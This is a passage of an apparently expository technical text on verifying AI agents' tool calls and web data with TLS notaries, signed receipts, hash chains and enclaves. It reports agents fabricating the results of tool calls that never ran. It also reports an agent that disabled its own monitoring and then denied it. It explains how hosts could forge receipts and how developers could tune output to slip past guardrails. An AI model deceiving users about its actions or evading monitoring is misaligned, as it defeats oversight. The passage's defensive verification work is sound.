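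This works only if the packets that the notary recorded came from the website. During the handshake, the server proves its identity by signing a fresh random number. After that, the notary can identify the server only by network information such as its IP address, as Zhang and colleagues explain in describing a proxy version of DECO. A client who injected packets between the notary and the server could forge the response, since the client has the session keys. The client could do this, for example, by corrupting the notary's DNS records, which translate website names into addresses, or by hijacking BGP, the system networks use to exchange routing information.

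Zhang and colleagues consider BGP attacks hard to carry out in practice. They suggest placing notaries in different regions and revoking proofs from affected sessions, since such attacks are often discovered afterwards. Revocation would help with something like a digital identity card, but not with a contract that has already paid out.

Proxies have practical drawbacks too. The notary learns which website the client is using, and the website sees the notary's address instead of the client's. Many websites block traffic from data centres. Routing the connection through a home internet address gets around the block, but adds another party to a path that has to be secure.

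Companies sell both proxy and joint-handshake designs under the name "zkTLS". Some also use the name for enclaves that read the page directly, which Allen and colleagues call a misnomer because these enclaves involve no zero-knowledge proof. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the name which party could forge a reading.

### TLSNotary in 2026

TLSNotary is more than ten years old, but the current version is a complete rewrite from 2022. In 2019, DECO objected that TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of TLS and gave the user no privacy from the oracle. TLSNotary's developers have since archived the old versions, including a tool called PageSigner, because of a security vulnerability.

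In November 2025, the TLSNotary code repository still carried a warning against using the software in production. TLSNotary has since released Beta 1 and reported real-world deployments. PSE planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026, according to its May 2026 roadmap, *TLSNotary*, which listed an internal security review with AI tools as in progress. DECO's theorem applies to DECO's protocol, so it cannot replace a review of TLSNotary's code.

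The roadmap also listed support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol, as paused. TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, which nearly all websites still accept. If a bank stopped accepting TLS 1.2, its customers could no longer use TLSNotary to prove anything about their accounts.

Speed depends heavily on the connection. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports benchmarks in which a joint-handshake session took 4.0 seconds on fibre and 14.9 seconds on cable. Much of that time is spent transferring data. The project estimates that the client uploads 39 MB for a 1 KB request and a 100 KB response. Proxy mode is about ten times as fast, according to TLSNotary (2026), but the project recommends the joint handshake when the stakes are high or the client has a reason to cheat.

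### Notary or enclave

The company Peer runs a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and its contracts release funds once a signature confirms that a payment took place. Peer used to obtain that signature through a notary, a proxy that it ran itself. In 2026, it switched to an AWS Nitro enclave, which cut the wait from about thirty seconds to less than one.

TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) criticises the move and admits that it is not neutral. It concedes that the enclave makes forgery harder. Peer alone used to hold the signing key, so one dishonest or hacked operator could confirm a payment that never happened. Now a forger would have to compromise Amazon's keys or its isolation.

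The criticism concerns privacy. The user's login used to go only to the payment site, and the proxy saw only encrypted traffic. Now the user's software encrypts the login for the enclave, which signs in and reads the whole page. Peer says the login stays in memory for about a second. But if an attacker forged Nitro's attestation, the software would encrypt the login for the attacker, and every signature would still look valid. When the criticism was made, Peer had also not yet published the enclave's code, so outsiders could not tell which program its measurement identified.

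| Design | Who sees the page, besides the website | Who could forge a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Joint handshake | The client | The client and notary together |
| Proxy | The client | The client and notary together, or a client who can tamper with the notary's connection to the website |
| Enclave that reads the page | The enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave's isolation or controls the maker's keys |

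None of these designs requires changes to the website, a point that *πCreds* (2026) calls critical. The choice depends on who bears which risk. A supplier checking whether a payment is real has good reason to prefer the enclave to a single notary it knows little about. The company whose bank login goes into the enclave risks more, because a stolen login can do more damage than one false reading.

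### When the client and notary collude

The client and notary together hold the complete session keys, so if they cooperate they can fabricate any session, just as a client could without a notary. A web proof is therefore fully convincing only to the party that acted as the notary. In the balance example, the supplier was the notary, so it had to trust only the bank. If the supplier had been offline and the company had chosen the notary, the supplier might have had little more than the company's word.

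A smart contract is always in this weaker position because it cannot take part in a TLS session. It can only check a notary's signature, much as it would check Town Crier's. For this reason, the TLSNotary project says that its protocol does not solve the oracle problem.

One remedy is to require signatures from several independent notaries, so a dishonest client has to corrupt most of them. The client then has to run a session with each notary, and a fast-moving price may differ from one session to the next. A stronger version would use MPC to split the notary's role among several parties, so no machine could sign alone. As of June 2026, TLSNotary considered this not yet practical.

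Another remedy is to run the notary inside an enclave. Only the published code can then use the signing key, and it signs only sessions that it took part in. TLSNotary recommends this combination because the notary still sees only encrypted data. Somebody who broke into the enclave could forge readings with a client's help but could not read the client's page or password.

The enclave gives less protection if the notary inside it is a proxy. A proxy design assumes that nobody interferes with traffic between the notary and the website, but an enclave's traffic passes through its host. A host working with the client could let the genuine handshake through, then replace the website's response with one the client had encrypted under the session keys. The code in the enclave would find every authentication tag correct and sign the forged response. This attack fails with a joint handshake, because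 the client does not have the complete keys until it has committed to the response.

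## Signed receipts for tool calls

Town Crier and TLSNotary produce evidence of what a website sent. The simplest evidence of what an agent did is a receipt, which is a signed record of one tool call. The runtime usually makes the receipt as it carries out the call. Receipts need neither special hardware nor a notary, and they take almost no computation to produce. They are useful because agents' own reports are sometimes false. How often this happens depends a good deal on the software around the model.

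### Calls that fail and calls that never ran

Researchers use "hallucinated" for two different problems with tool calls. An agent may make a call that cannot work, such as one to open a file that doesn't exist, or it may report the result of a call that never ran.

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted invalid tool calls made by SWE-agent, a coding agent, on real software issues. From a public collection of 80,036 runs, they kept at most one failed and one successful run per issue, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. Two annotators compared each suspicious call with the state of the files at that moment, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 invalid calls, about 8 percent of the total. About 85 percent of the invalid calls involved a wrong file path or a missing Python module or function. Invalid calls occurred in 47 percent of the failed runs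 and 32 percent of the successful ones.

An invalid call wastes time, but it does not by itself mislead the user, because it produces an error that both the agent and the runtime can detect. A program can catch many of these errors before the call runs. Shan and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the files and modules named in a call exist, in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. In a test on 2,508 labelled actions, 94 percent of the actions it flagged were invalid.

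A report of a call that never ran is worse for the company with the $142 invoice, because there is no error message to find. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 agents given simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. An agent counted as fabricating if it obtained no tool output but still reported a result or a completed action. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o, 38.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest. These figures are lower bounds, because Gurram's rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged.

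Much of the fabrication came from the harness, Gurram's term for the runtime. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same stretch of text. The harness prioritised the final answer, so it ended the run without executing the request, and the model's guess at the result became its report. A different interface can change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 percent with native function calling, a built-in format for tool requests.

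The rates therefore describe particular models in a particular harness, and those models are now old, so 42.5 percent is not an estimate for a current agent. The more lasting result is that fabricated reports are hard to recognise from their text. A simple text-matching score marked 63.4 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, but the figure fell to 5.6 percent when Gurram checked the tool calls. In eight of the runs that three annotators labelled, the majority also accepted a plausible answer although no tool had run.

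The first two versions of Gurram's study relied on such scores, and Gurram has since withdrawn several claims based on them. One was an estimate that an error in a call spreads to the final answer with a probability of about 0.62. The scoring defined the stages of spreading partly by whether the final answer was wrong, so it could not measure how those stages led to a wrong answer. Gurram also withdrew the claim that a simple monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, because the monitor had lowered the number of wrong answers mainly by withholding more answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had earlier appeared to reject 95 percent of the errors that Gurram planted in its calls, but it had made hardly any calls.

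Newer agents also make false reports. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's monitoring integration and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A receipt for the invoice

Suppose that the company's runtime does send the payment request. It could then produce a receipt like this one, which combines fields from several published formats:

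```
id           r-042
tool         send_payment
input_hash   SHA-256 of {"amount":142,"invoice":"207","payee":"..."}
output_hash  SHA-256 of {"reference":"...","status":"accepted"}
status       success
time         2026-11-30T10:14:07Z
previous     SHA-256 of receipt r-041
key_id       company-runtime-1
signature    ...
```

The identifier lets the agent's reply refer to this specific call. If the agent cites receipt r-050 but the runtime never issued it, the bookkeeper can detect the invalid citation.

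The input hash commits the runtime to the details of the request without putting them in the receipt. To check the payment, the bookkeeper writes out the request that the invoice calls for, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the receipt. Both sides must write the request identically, because a different order of fields or an extra space would change the hash. Many formats therefore use a standard called JCS, which sorts the fields and removes extra spaces.

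This comparison matters because the call may have run with the wrong details. Gurram changed one value in an agent's first call after the model had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent, and the agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. A receipt for a payment to the wrong supplier would still have a valid signature, so somebody has to compare the input with the invoice.

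A plain hash does not hide short inputs well. Someone who obtained the receipt and knew the supplier and invoice number could hash the request with every likely amount until one matched. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes an optional feature that prevents this by adding at least 16 random bytes to each field before hashing it. The company can then reveal the payee to an auditor while keeping the amount private.

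The output hash lets the bookkeeper check the response in the same way. If the agent reports that the payment company answered "paid", the bookkeeper can retrieve the stored response, confirm that its hash matches, and see that the company answered "accepted". The runtime has to store the response because nobody can recover it from the hash. The status field records only whether the call itself succeeded, not whether the supplier has the money.

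The time on a receipt comes from the signer's own clock, so a signer could backdate it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, addresses one version of this problem, in which someone steals a signing key and dates false receipts to before the theft, when the key was still good. To decide whether the key was valid, Figuera's protocol uses the time at which a public log recorded the receipt instead of the date in the receipt.

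Some formats require much more information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires each receipt to identify the person the agent acted for, the agent, the account it used and its permissions at the time. If a manager had to approve the payment, the receipt must also contain the manager's identity, decision and time of approval. After a mistaken payment, those fields would help the company establish who authorised it as well as what happened.

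### Permission to act

Several products issue "receipts" for tool calls that record that a set of rules allowed the call, not that the call happened. In an example from Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a tutorial for developers, the software checks three requests against a policy. It allows the two that would read data and refuses the one that would delete a file. It signs a receipt for each decision, although the example contains no tool that could read or delete anything.

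Under Farley's draft, from which Microsoft took the design of its signed receipts, an "allow" receipt shows that the policy permitted the action, and a verifier must not treat it as evidence that the tool ran. The draft calls for another receipt as that evidence, issued after the call returns and linking the decision to the outcome. The bookkeeper could easily confuse the two, since both would contain the payment tool's name, a time and a valid signature. A receipt without an output hash or some other record of the response should raise suspicion.

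### Checking the agent's reply against its receipts

A false report goes uncorrected unless somebody compares it with the receipt. Basu built NabaOS, which makes this comparison automatically. The runtime executes each tool call, signs and stores a receipt, and passes the tool's output to the model together with the receipt's identifier. The model cannot forge a receipt because it has no access to the signing key.

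When the model writes its reply, it labels each factual claim by its source and cites a receipt if there is one. Basu took the categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified sources of knowledge. They include results a tool returned, inferences the model made, and claims that a search found nothing. A separate program then checks the claims against the receipts. If the agent reports five unpaid invoices and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. If the agent says that the supplier seems annoyed about the delay, the program checks that the supplier's emails exist and presents the claim as an inference.

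Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 contained no errors, and Basu inserted one of six kinds of error into each of the rest:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| A search that supposedly found nothing | 91.3% |
| A changed fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| A changed count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
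| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds per response, and the system raised false alarms on 4 percent of the error-free scenarios. The best of the other methods Basu tried, a trained classifier, caught 68 percent of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is 87 percent. It is also unclear why any of the invented tool calls went undetected, since Basu inserted them as references to identifiers that did not exist, and a lookup should find every one.

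A test with inserted errors cannot measure how often real agents make false reports, or how many of those NabaOS would catch. Basu made the errors by editing correct replies, for instance changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and NabaOS receipts record such counts. A real agent might write "I've taken care of the invoice", citing no receipt and giving no number to compare, or summarise a long response in a slightly misleading way. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and occur in different proportions. The test is reasonable evidence that comparing claims with receipts works when a false claim contradicts a specific field.

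The method also depends on the model labelling its responses correctly. Depending on the model, 85 to 92 percent of responses included the required labels, and NabaOS treated the rest as having no evidence. A model that always labelled its inferences as tool output could get past some of the checks, but it still could not produce a receipt for a call that never ran.

### Who can check a signature

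NabaOS signs its receipts with an HMAC, a tag computed from a message and a secret key. The verifier checks the tag by recomputing it with the same key and comparing the two. Anyone who can check an HMAC can therefore also create one. The tags in a TLS session have the same weakness.

An HMAC is good enough for Basu's purpose, because the runtime both makes and checks the receipts, and only the model needs to be kept away from the key. It would not help the company convince its supplier. The supplier would need the key to check a receipt but could then use it to write its own, and an arbitrator shown two conflicting receipts could not tell which was real.

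A public-key signature solves this, because the supplier, an auditor and a court can all check the receipt with the runtime's public key but cannot use that key to forge one. Most of the newer formats use Ed25519, a fast signature scheme. The extra computing time is negligible. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related system, also built on Ed25519 and SHA-256, that needs about 97 microseconds for verification.

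The verifier has to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt. The company could publish the key on its website or give it to the auditor in advance. If the verifier relied on a key enclosed in the receipt, a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would verify. Farley's draft forbids verifiers to rely on an enclosed key unless a trusted source independently confirms it. It calls a signature checked only against an enclosed key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Farley added the rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed this weakness.

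A signature of either kind protects only the fields it covers. In Basu's receipt format, the HMAC covers the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time, but not the result count or the facts extracted from the output. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count of three to five without invalidating the HMAC. A verifier who still had the tool's original output could catch the change by checking that output against the output hash and recounting the results.

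### Chains and missing receipts

Signatures on individual receipts do not reveal that one is missing, so many systems link the receipts in a hash chain, in which each receipt contains the hash of the one before. In the example, r-042 contains the hash of r-041. If somebody later altered r-041, removed it, or inserted a new receipt after it, the hash in r-042 would no longer match the receipt before it.

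The end of the chain has no such protection. Microsoft's tutorial explains that a deletion breaks the chain because the next receipt points to one that no longer exists, but no receipt follows the last one. Suppose the agent pays the invoice twice and the second payment is its last action of the day. The host can delete that receipt without breaking the rest of the chain. Farley's draft notes that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide, and says that a verifier with only the chain may report that the receipts are intact but not that the set is complete.

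To detect such a deletion, the verifier needs a signed statement of the number of receipts and the last hash at some point in time. This statement must be stored where the host can't delete it along with the receipts. The runtime could send it to the auditor every evening or post it to a public log. A blockchain would work too, and one entry a day would cost far less than an entry for every tool call.

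A chain also does not stop the signer from writing a different history, signing it and linking it correctly. The signer could even keep two histories and show one to the auditor and the other to the tax office. Both would pass every check, so the auditor and the tax office could discover this only by comparing what they had received or by relying on a log that independent witnesses monitor. Zhou's system makes rewriting harder in dealings between two agents by having both sign the record of each exchange.

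A tool call that never goes through the signer has no receipt, so it leaves no gap in the chain. Farley's format, for example, usually relies on a proxy between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the agent can also run shell commands, it may be able to contact the payment company directly, and the proxy would not record the request. Giving the payment password only to the signer would reduce this risk, because a payment request sent by any other route would fail.

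NabaOS has the same problem with agents that browse the web on somebody else's system, where its runtime cannot observe the individual steps. It checks the results instead, for example by opening each web page that the agent cites. Another approach is to record actions at a lower level. According to Figuera, the system proposed in *Right to History* observes every action from the operating system's kernel and keeps the log on the owner's machine. This requires the owner to control the machine, which a company that rents its agent as an online service does not.

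### Signatures from model providers

Two of the four large model providers compared in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) already sign some of what their models produce. Anthropic signs the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. When a customer's software sends that reasoning back on a later turn, Anthropic's servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. Google does something similar with Gemini 3 and also applies its signatures to tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the format of tool calls but does not sign them, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs without signing each call.

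Ansari rates this kind of signing as ready for use but notes that the signatures are for the provider's own checks and do not let third parties verify where a call came from, so the company's auditor would need Google's help to use one. With that help, the signature might show that Gemini generated a call to pay a certain supplier, which would be useful if the host claimed that the model had chosen the wrong payee. It could not show that the runtime sent the payment, because the provider signs the call before anyone acts on it.

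### Drafts, not standards

Receipts have no agreed format. Farley's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal posted through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission marked as work in progress, and the August 2026 version expires on March 2, 2027. Figuera also discusses a draft by Joseph Michalak, in which a gateway at the edge of the operator's network signs receipts and submits them to a public log. An IETF working group called SCITT is developing standards for such logs, but Figuera found in May 2026 that none of the group's drafts covered agents' tool calls.

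The details of these formats are still changing. Farley's draft allows two layouts for a receipt, and the signature covers different bytes in each, so a verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine receipt. A reviewer who built an independent verifier found that sections of the draft's previous version contradicted each other about what to sign. A company that adopts one of these formats now should keep the verification software along with the receipts, because a later version may not accept them.

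The draft is more valuable for its rules about outside evidence. For example, the runtime may write in a receipt that the bank has confirmed the supplier's identity, but this doesn't prove that the bank did so. Farley requires the bank's signature, checked with a key that the verifier obtained elsewhere and knows to be outside the receipt signer's control. Even then, the signature shows only that the bank made the statement, and the verifier has to judge whether the statement is recent and relevant to this payment.

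### When the host signs for itself

The main weakness of receipts is that the party whose honesty is in doubt often holds the signing key. Suppose the company rents its agent from a host that charges for each completed task. The host never contacts the payment company. Instead, it makes up a response with the word "accepted", computes the hashes, signs the receipt and adds it to the chain. The agent then accurately repeats what the runtime told it. NabaOS would find that the reply matched the receipt, and the auditor would find a valid signature and an unbroken chain.

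Basu designed NabaOS to catch the model's errors and warns that anyone who obtains the key can forge receipts. Figuera points out that its receipts cannot protect against a compromised operator, because the runtime that signs them is on the agent's side. Public-key signatures do not change this, because in most of the formats Figuera surveyed, the signer is the agent's platform, a proxy or a gateway, all of which the operator usually controls.

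In Figuera's alternative, a protocol called Sello, the service that receives the tool call signs the receipt. The payment company would sign a receipt for the request it received and the response it gave, encrypt the contents so that only the agent's owner could read them, and post the result to a public log. The signed token that authorises the agent to make payments would specify the encryption key, so the host could not substitute its own. The owner would search the log for receipts linked to that token. If the agent reported a payment and the log had no receipt from the payment company, the owner would have good reason to doubt the report.

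| Design | Who signs | Who can check the signature | Could a dishonest host forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The runtime | Anyone with the secret key | Yes |
| Farley | Usually a proxy beside the agent | Anyone with the public key | Yes, if the host runs the proxy |
| Google's signed tool calls | The model provider | The provider | No, but they cover only the request |
| Figuera | The called service | Anyone with the service's public key | Not without the service's help |

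Sello needs the cooperation of every service whose calls the owner wants to verify, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to cooperate. A service could also collude with the host. For most tool calls, then, the only available receipt is one that the runtime signs. The company can use that receipt to catch a confused model, but guarding against the host would require a signer whose key the host cannot use at will, such as one inside an enclave.

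## Attested tool calls through enclaves and notaries

Town Crier and TLSNotary let a relying party check what a website sent without trusting the machine that fetched it. The same methods can check an AI agent's tool calls when the agent runs on someone else's machine. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general account of how to do this. VET stands for verifiable execution traces. The paper gives practical reasons to distrust hosts. Some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others allegedly manipulated their agents' output to advertise crypto tokens or approve salary payments.

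Many agents consist of a small program on the host's machine that calls a model through one company's API and tools through other companies' APIs. VET treats those companies as honest and the host as the attacker. The host may swap the model, alter inputs or outputs, or invent results, but it can't break standard cryptography.

### An agent as a model plus tools

Grigor and colleagues start with a simple definition of an agent. A tool is a function that takes a string and returns a string. The core is the model. Given the transcript so far, it returns some text and a set of tool calls, each with a tool's name and an input. An agent is a core together with a list of tools it may use. The runtime adds each result to the transcript and calls the core again, and the execution trace records every round:

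```
τ  = ( (y0, T0), (y1, T1), ..., (yn, Tn) )
Tj = { (t, x, r), ... }
```

Here yj is the text the model wrote in round j. Each entry in Tj contains a tool t, the input x it received and the result r it returned. In the invoice example, T0 holds the payment tool, the request to pay the supplier $142, and the response "accepted". The text y1 is "payment sent", and T1 is empty.

An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace of the agent, either as text or as tool input. So "payment sent" is authentic if the model wrote it after receiving a genuine response, whether or not the supplier has the money.

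To prove that a trace is valid, the host collects a proof for each model call and each tool call. The verifier checks every proof, then checks that each tool received the input the model requested and that the tool's result appears in the transcript the model received next. These comparisons stop the host from changing $142 to $1,420 on the way to the payment company, or "rejected" to "accepted" on the way back. A receipt signed by the host's own runtime does not protect against such changes.

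### The identity document

A verifier has to know which model and tools the agent should have, and what counts as proof for each. VET puts this information in an Agent Identity Document. A model's entry might give the model's name, the address of the provider's API, and the public key of the notary that will attest to the sessions. The entry for a tool behind an enclave might give the enclave's type and public key.

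An entry can also contain the hashes of two small functions. One turns the model's request into a web request, and the other extracts the result from the website's response. Fixing these functions in advance keeps the host from sending the website something other than what the model requested, or quoting the wrong part of a genuine response. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so changing the model or notary changes the identifier.

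A developer who hosts an agent and also runs the notary named in the agent's document can forge any session and still pass every check. A user therefore has to compare hashes and also find out who controls the keys listed in the document.

### How separate proofs combine

Grigor and colleagues prove a theorem about the strength of the whole trace. Each type of proof withstands some attackers and not others. Write Adv(core) for the set of attackers that the model's proof withstands, and do the same for each tool. If every component's proof works as specified, the proof of the whole trace withstands

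```
Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ ...
```

The symbol ∩ means that an attacker must belong to all of the sets, so the trace is safe only against attackers that every component proof withstands.

Suppose a notary attests to an agent's model calls and an enclave attests to its price lookups. An attacker who controls the notary can forge the model's decisions, and an attacker who can extract the enclave's key can forge the prices. The whole trace is safe only from attackers who can do neither. Using two methods therefore exposes the trace to the weaknesses of both, unless both methods cover the same call.

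The theorem follows by contradiction. If a verifier accepted a false trace whose pieces all fit together, at least one component's proof would be false, which contradicts the assumption about that component. Each step has a tiny chance of forgery, and the trace has a limited number of steps, so the total chance is also tiny.

### One payment through an enclave proxy

The simplest way to prove a tool call is to send it through a proxy in an enclave, much as Town Crier fetched web pages. If the company's agent paid its invoice this way, the call would run as follows:

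1. The model's provider returns a response that asks for the payment tool and gives the payee, the amount and the invoice number. The host obtains a proof of this response too.
2. The runtime turns the call into a web request, adds the company's login details for the payment service, and sends it to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the payment company's certificate, opens an encrypted connection and forwards the request.
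4. The payment company returns "accepted". The proxy signs the request and response with a key that never leaves the enclave.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the key in the identity document, and confirms from an attestation that the key belongs to the published proxy code. It then compares the request with what the model asked for.

Town Crier only read information, whereas this proxy carries out the action it reports on. If it delivered the payment request twice, the company might pay twice. Any inspection of the proxy's code therefore has to cover how it handles errors and retries.

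The proxy also sees everything in plain text, including login details. Grigor and colleagues consider it riskier to trust an enclave with secrets than to trust it to run the right code, because some attacks leak data from a chip without changing what it does. They recommend enclave proxies for public data, such as prices, and web proofs for calls that contain secrets.

### The same payment through a notary

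With a web proof, the runtime connects to the payment company directly, and the notary never sees the login details. The host shows the verifier only the payee, the amount and the word "accepted". The verifier makes the same comparisons as before but checks the notary's signature instead of the enclave's.

If the notary dropped out just after the request was sent, the payment might go through without any evidence. VET guarantees that a false proof will fail verification, but not that a proof will arrive. Its published tests covered calls to models and market-data services, not payments.

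### What the proofs cost in time

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, each with a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte response. They also ran conversations of 32 rounds with a notary. The table gives the average time per message in seconds:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, round 1 | Web proof, round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
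| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The proxy added about 1 to 20 percent to response time. Web proofs added roughly 15 to 80 percent to the first message, and by round 32 a message took about two to seven times as long as a direct call. The highest ratio was 7.9, for Mistral 3B. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically under three times, but four of the five models exceeded that by round 32.

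The delay in seconds was similar for every model, at about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds in the first round and 4 to 5 seconds in the last. It grows because each request to a model contains the whole conversation so far, all of which must pass through the joint encryption. For slower models, the delay is a smaller share of the total response time. The multiples for round 32 may be a little too high, since the direct calls contained only one short message and a longer conversation would slow them too.

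The first design was even slower. It kept one notarised connection open for the whole conversation. Setting up that connection took 9.8 seconds for six messages, and it could not handle more than six. The improved version opens a new connection for each message while the previous one is still in use, so the initial setup takes about 1.5 seconds. An agent can also keep requests short by periodically summarising older messages.

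Data size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session, or about ten thousand words of plain text. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB from the client. An agent that sent a model several long contracts would exceed both limits.

Running the notary itself in an enclave, as TLSNotary recommends, increased the duration of a 32-round conversation by only about 12%, from 136.1 to 152.0 seconds.

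### VeriTrade

VeriTrade, a trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built as a demonstration, uses both an enclave and a notary. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to trade, and places orders on the exchange CoW Swap. An enclave proxy attests to the market data. A notary attests to the requests sent to the model and its responses, because the requests contain an API key and perhaps a private prompt.

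Over 20 runs of each version, a decision took 5.80 seconds with a web proof for the model call and 4.20 seconds with an enclave proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds matter little to an agent that trades once an hour.

The trace that accompanies each trade proves which data VeriTrade received and what the model decided, but it does not include a proof for the order. If the model decided to buy ether and the host never placed the order, every proof in the trace would still be valid. Investors would have to check the exchange to see whether the trade took place.

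### A guardrail inside an enclave

VET proves what passed between the host's program and the services it called, without placing that program in an enclave. Another approach runs the program, or its most important part, inside an enclave and relies on hardware attestation to verify it.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and block unsafe ones. A developer can falsely claim to use a guardrail, and users can't inspect the agent to check, since its prompts may be a trade secret.

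The solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and controls everything going into and out of the agent. The enclave starts and measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent, so the measurement covers the wrapper and the guardrail but not the agent. When a user asks for proof, the enclave produces an attestation that contains this measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The user makes the usual checks on the attestation and also recomputes the hash.

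Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Verification caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the attestation and 100 to the response. They report an average added delay of 34 percent, although the four figures in their results range from 25 to 38 percent and average 30. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave needed a much larger server, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

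Jin and colleagues stress that a proof of guardrail does not prove that an agent is safe. The content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise on a copy until the agent's harmful messages get through. And if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not programs.

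The agent's model and Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on other companies' servers that the wrapper called through APIs. The attestation proves that the wrapper was written to call Llama Guard, but the user still has to trust the company that returned the result.

For the invoice, such an attestation would show that the reply "payment sent" came through the published wrapper. It would not show how the payment company responded, because the signed hash covers the conversation with the user but not the tool calls. A wrapper could add a hash of each tool request and response, which would serve as a receipt signed inside the enclave.

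### A whole agent inside an enclave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for cloud servers that runs agents and their model inside protected hardware. The agents run in a virtual machine that an AMD processor isolates from the cloud company, and the model runs on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with similar protection. Running the model this way requires a copy of its weights, so Omega suits open models better than those available only through an API.

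An orchestrator inside the virtual machine stands between the agents and everything else. When an agent requests a tool, the orchestrator checks the request against a written policy and either forwards the request or returns an error. The policy, which the agent cannot change, can limit which tools the agent uses, with what inputs and how often. For the invoice, it could allow one payment and require the user's approval first.

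Zhou points out that an attested agent in an enclave can still silently acquire new tools. The hardware measures a program when it starts, but many agents look up available tools as they run. Omega's orchestrator addresses this weakness by blocking a new tool unless the policy permits it.

Omega produces its evidence in two stages, because measuring everything for each task would be slow. The user first sends a nonce, a random number used once, and receives a report signed by the hardware. The report covers the platform's software, the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's own attestation, and a key for encrypting later messages. For each task, Omega measures the user's input, the policy and the result, and combines them with stored measurements of the agent's code and model. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, but adding a task's input and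 output took about 0.2 seconds.

The user also receives the relevant part of a log of each tool call and policy decision. Omega numbers its stored entries with a counter that the host cannot decrease, so replacing the log with an older copy would be detectable.

On a set of web tasks, each step in the prototype took 7 percent longer than with agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36 percent longer than with agents in containers, which are lighter and less isolated. The prototype did not yet have the internal barriers meant to keep agents away from the orchestrator, or the measured startup that the attestation depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add less than 0.1 percent. Their timings are good evidence that the design is fast enough, but do not test its security.

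Bodea and colleagues also used a program called Tamarin to prove that if a user accepts a task's report, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestations are sound. They do not claim that Omega resists physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from things like timing, or a host that switches it off. They also assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed inspection, so a model that tends to misread invoices will still misread them.

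### Standard formats for agents' records

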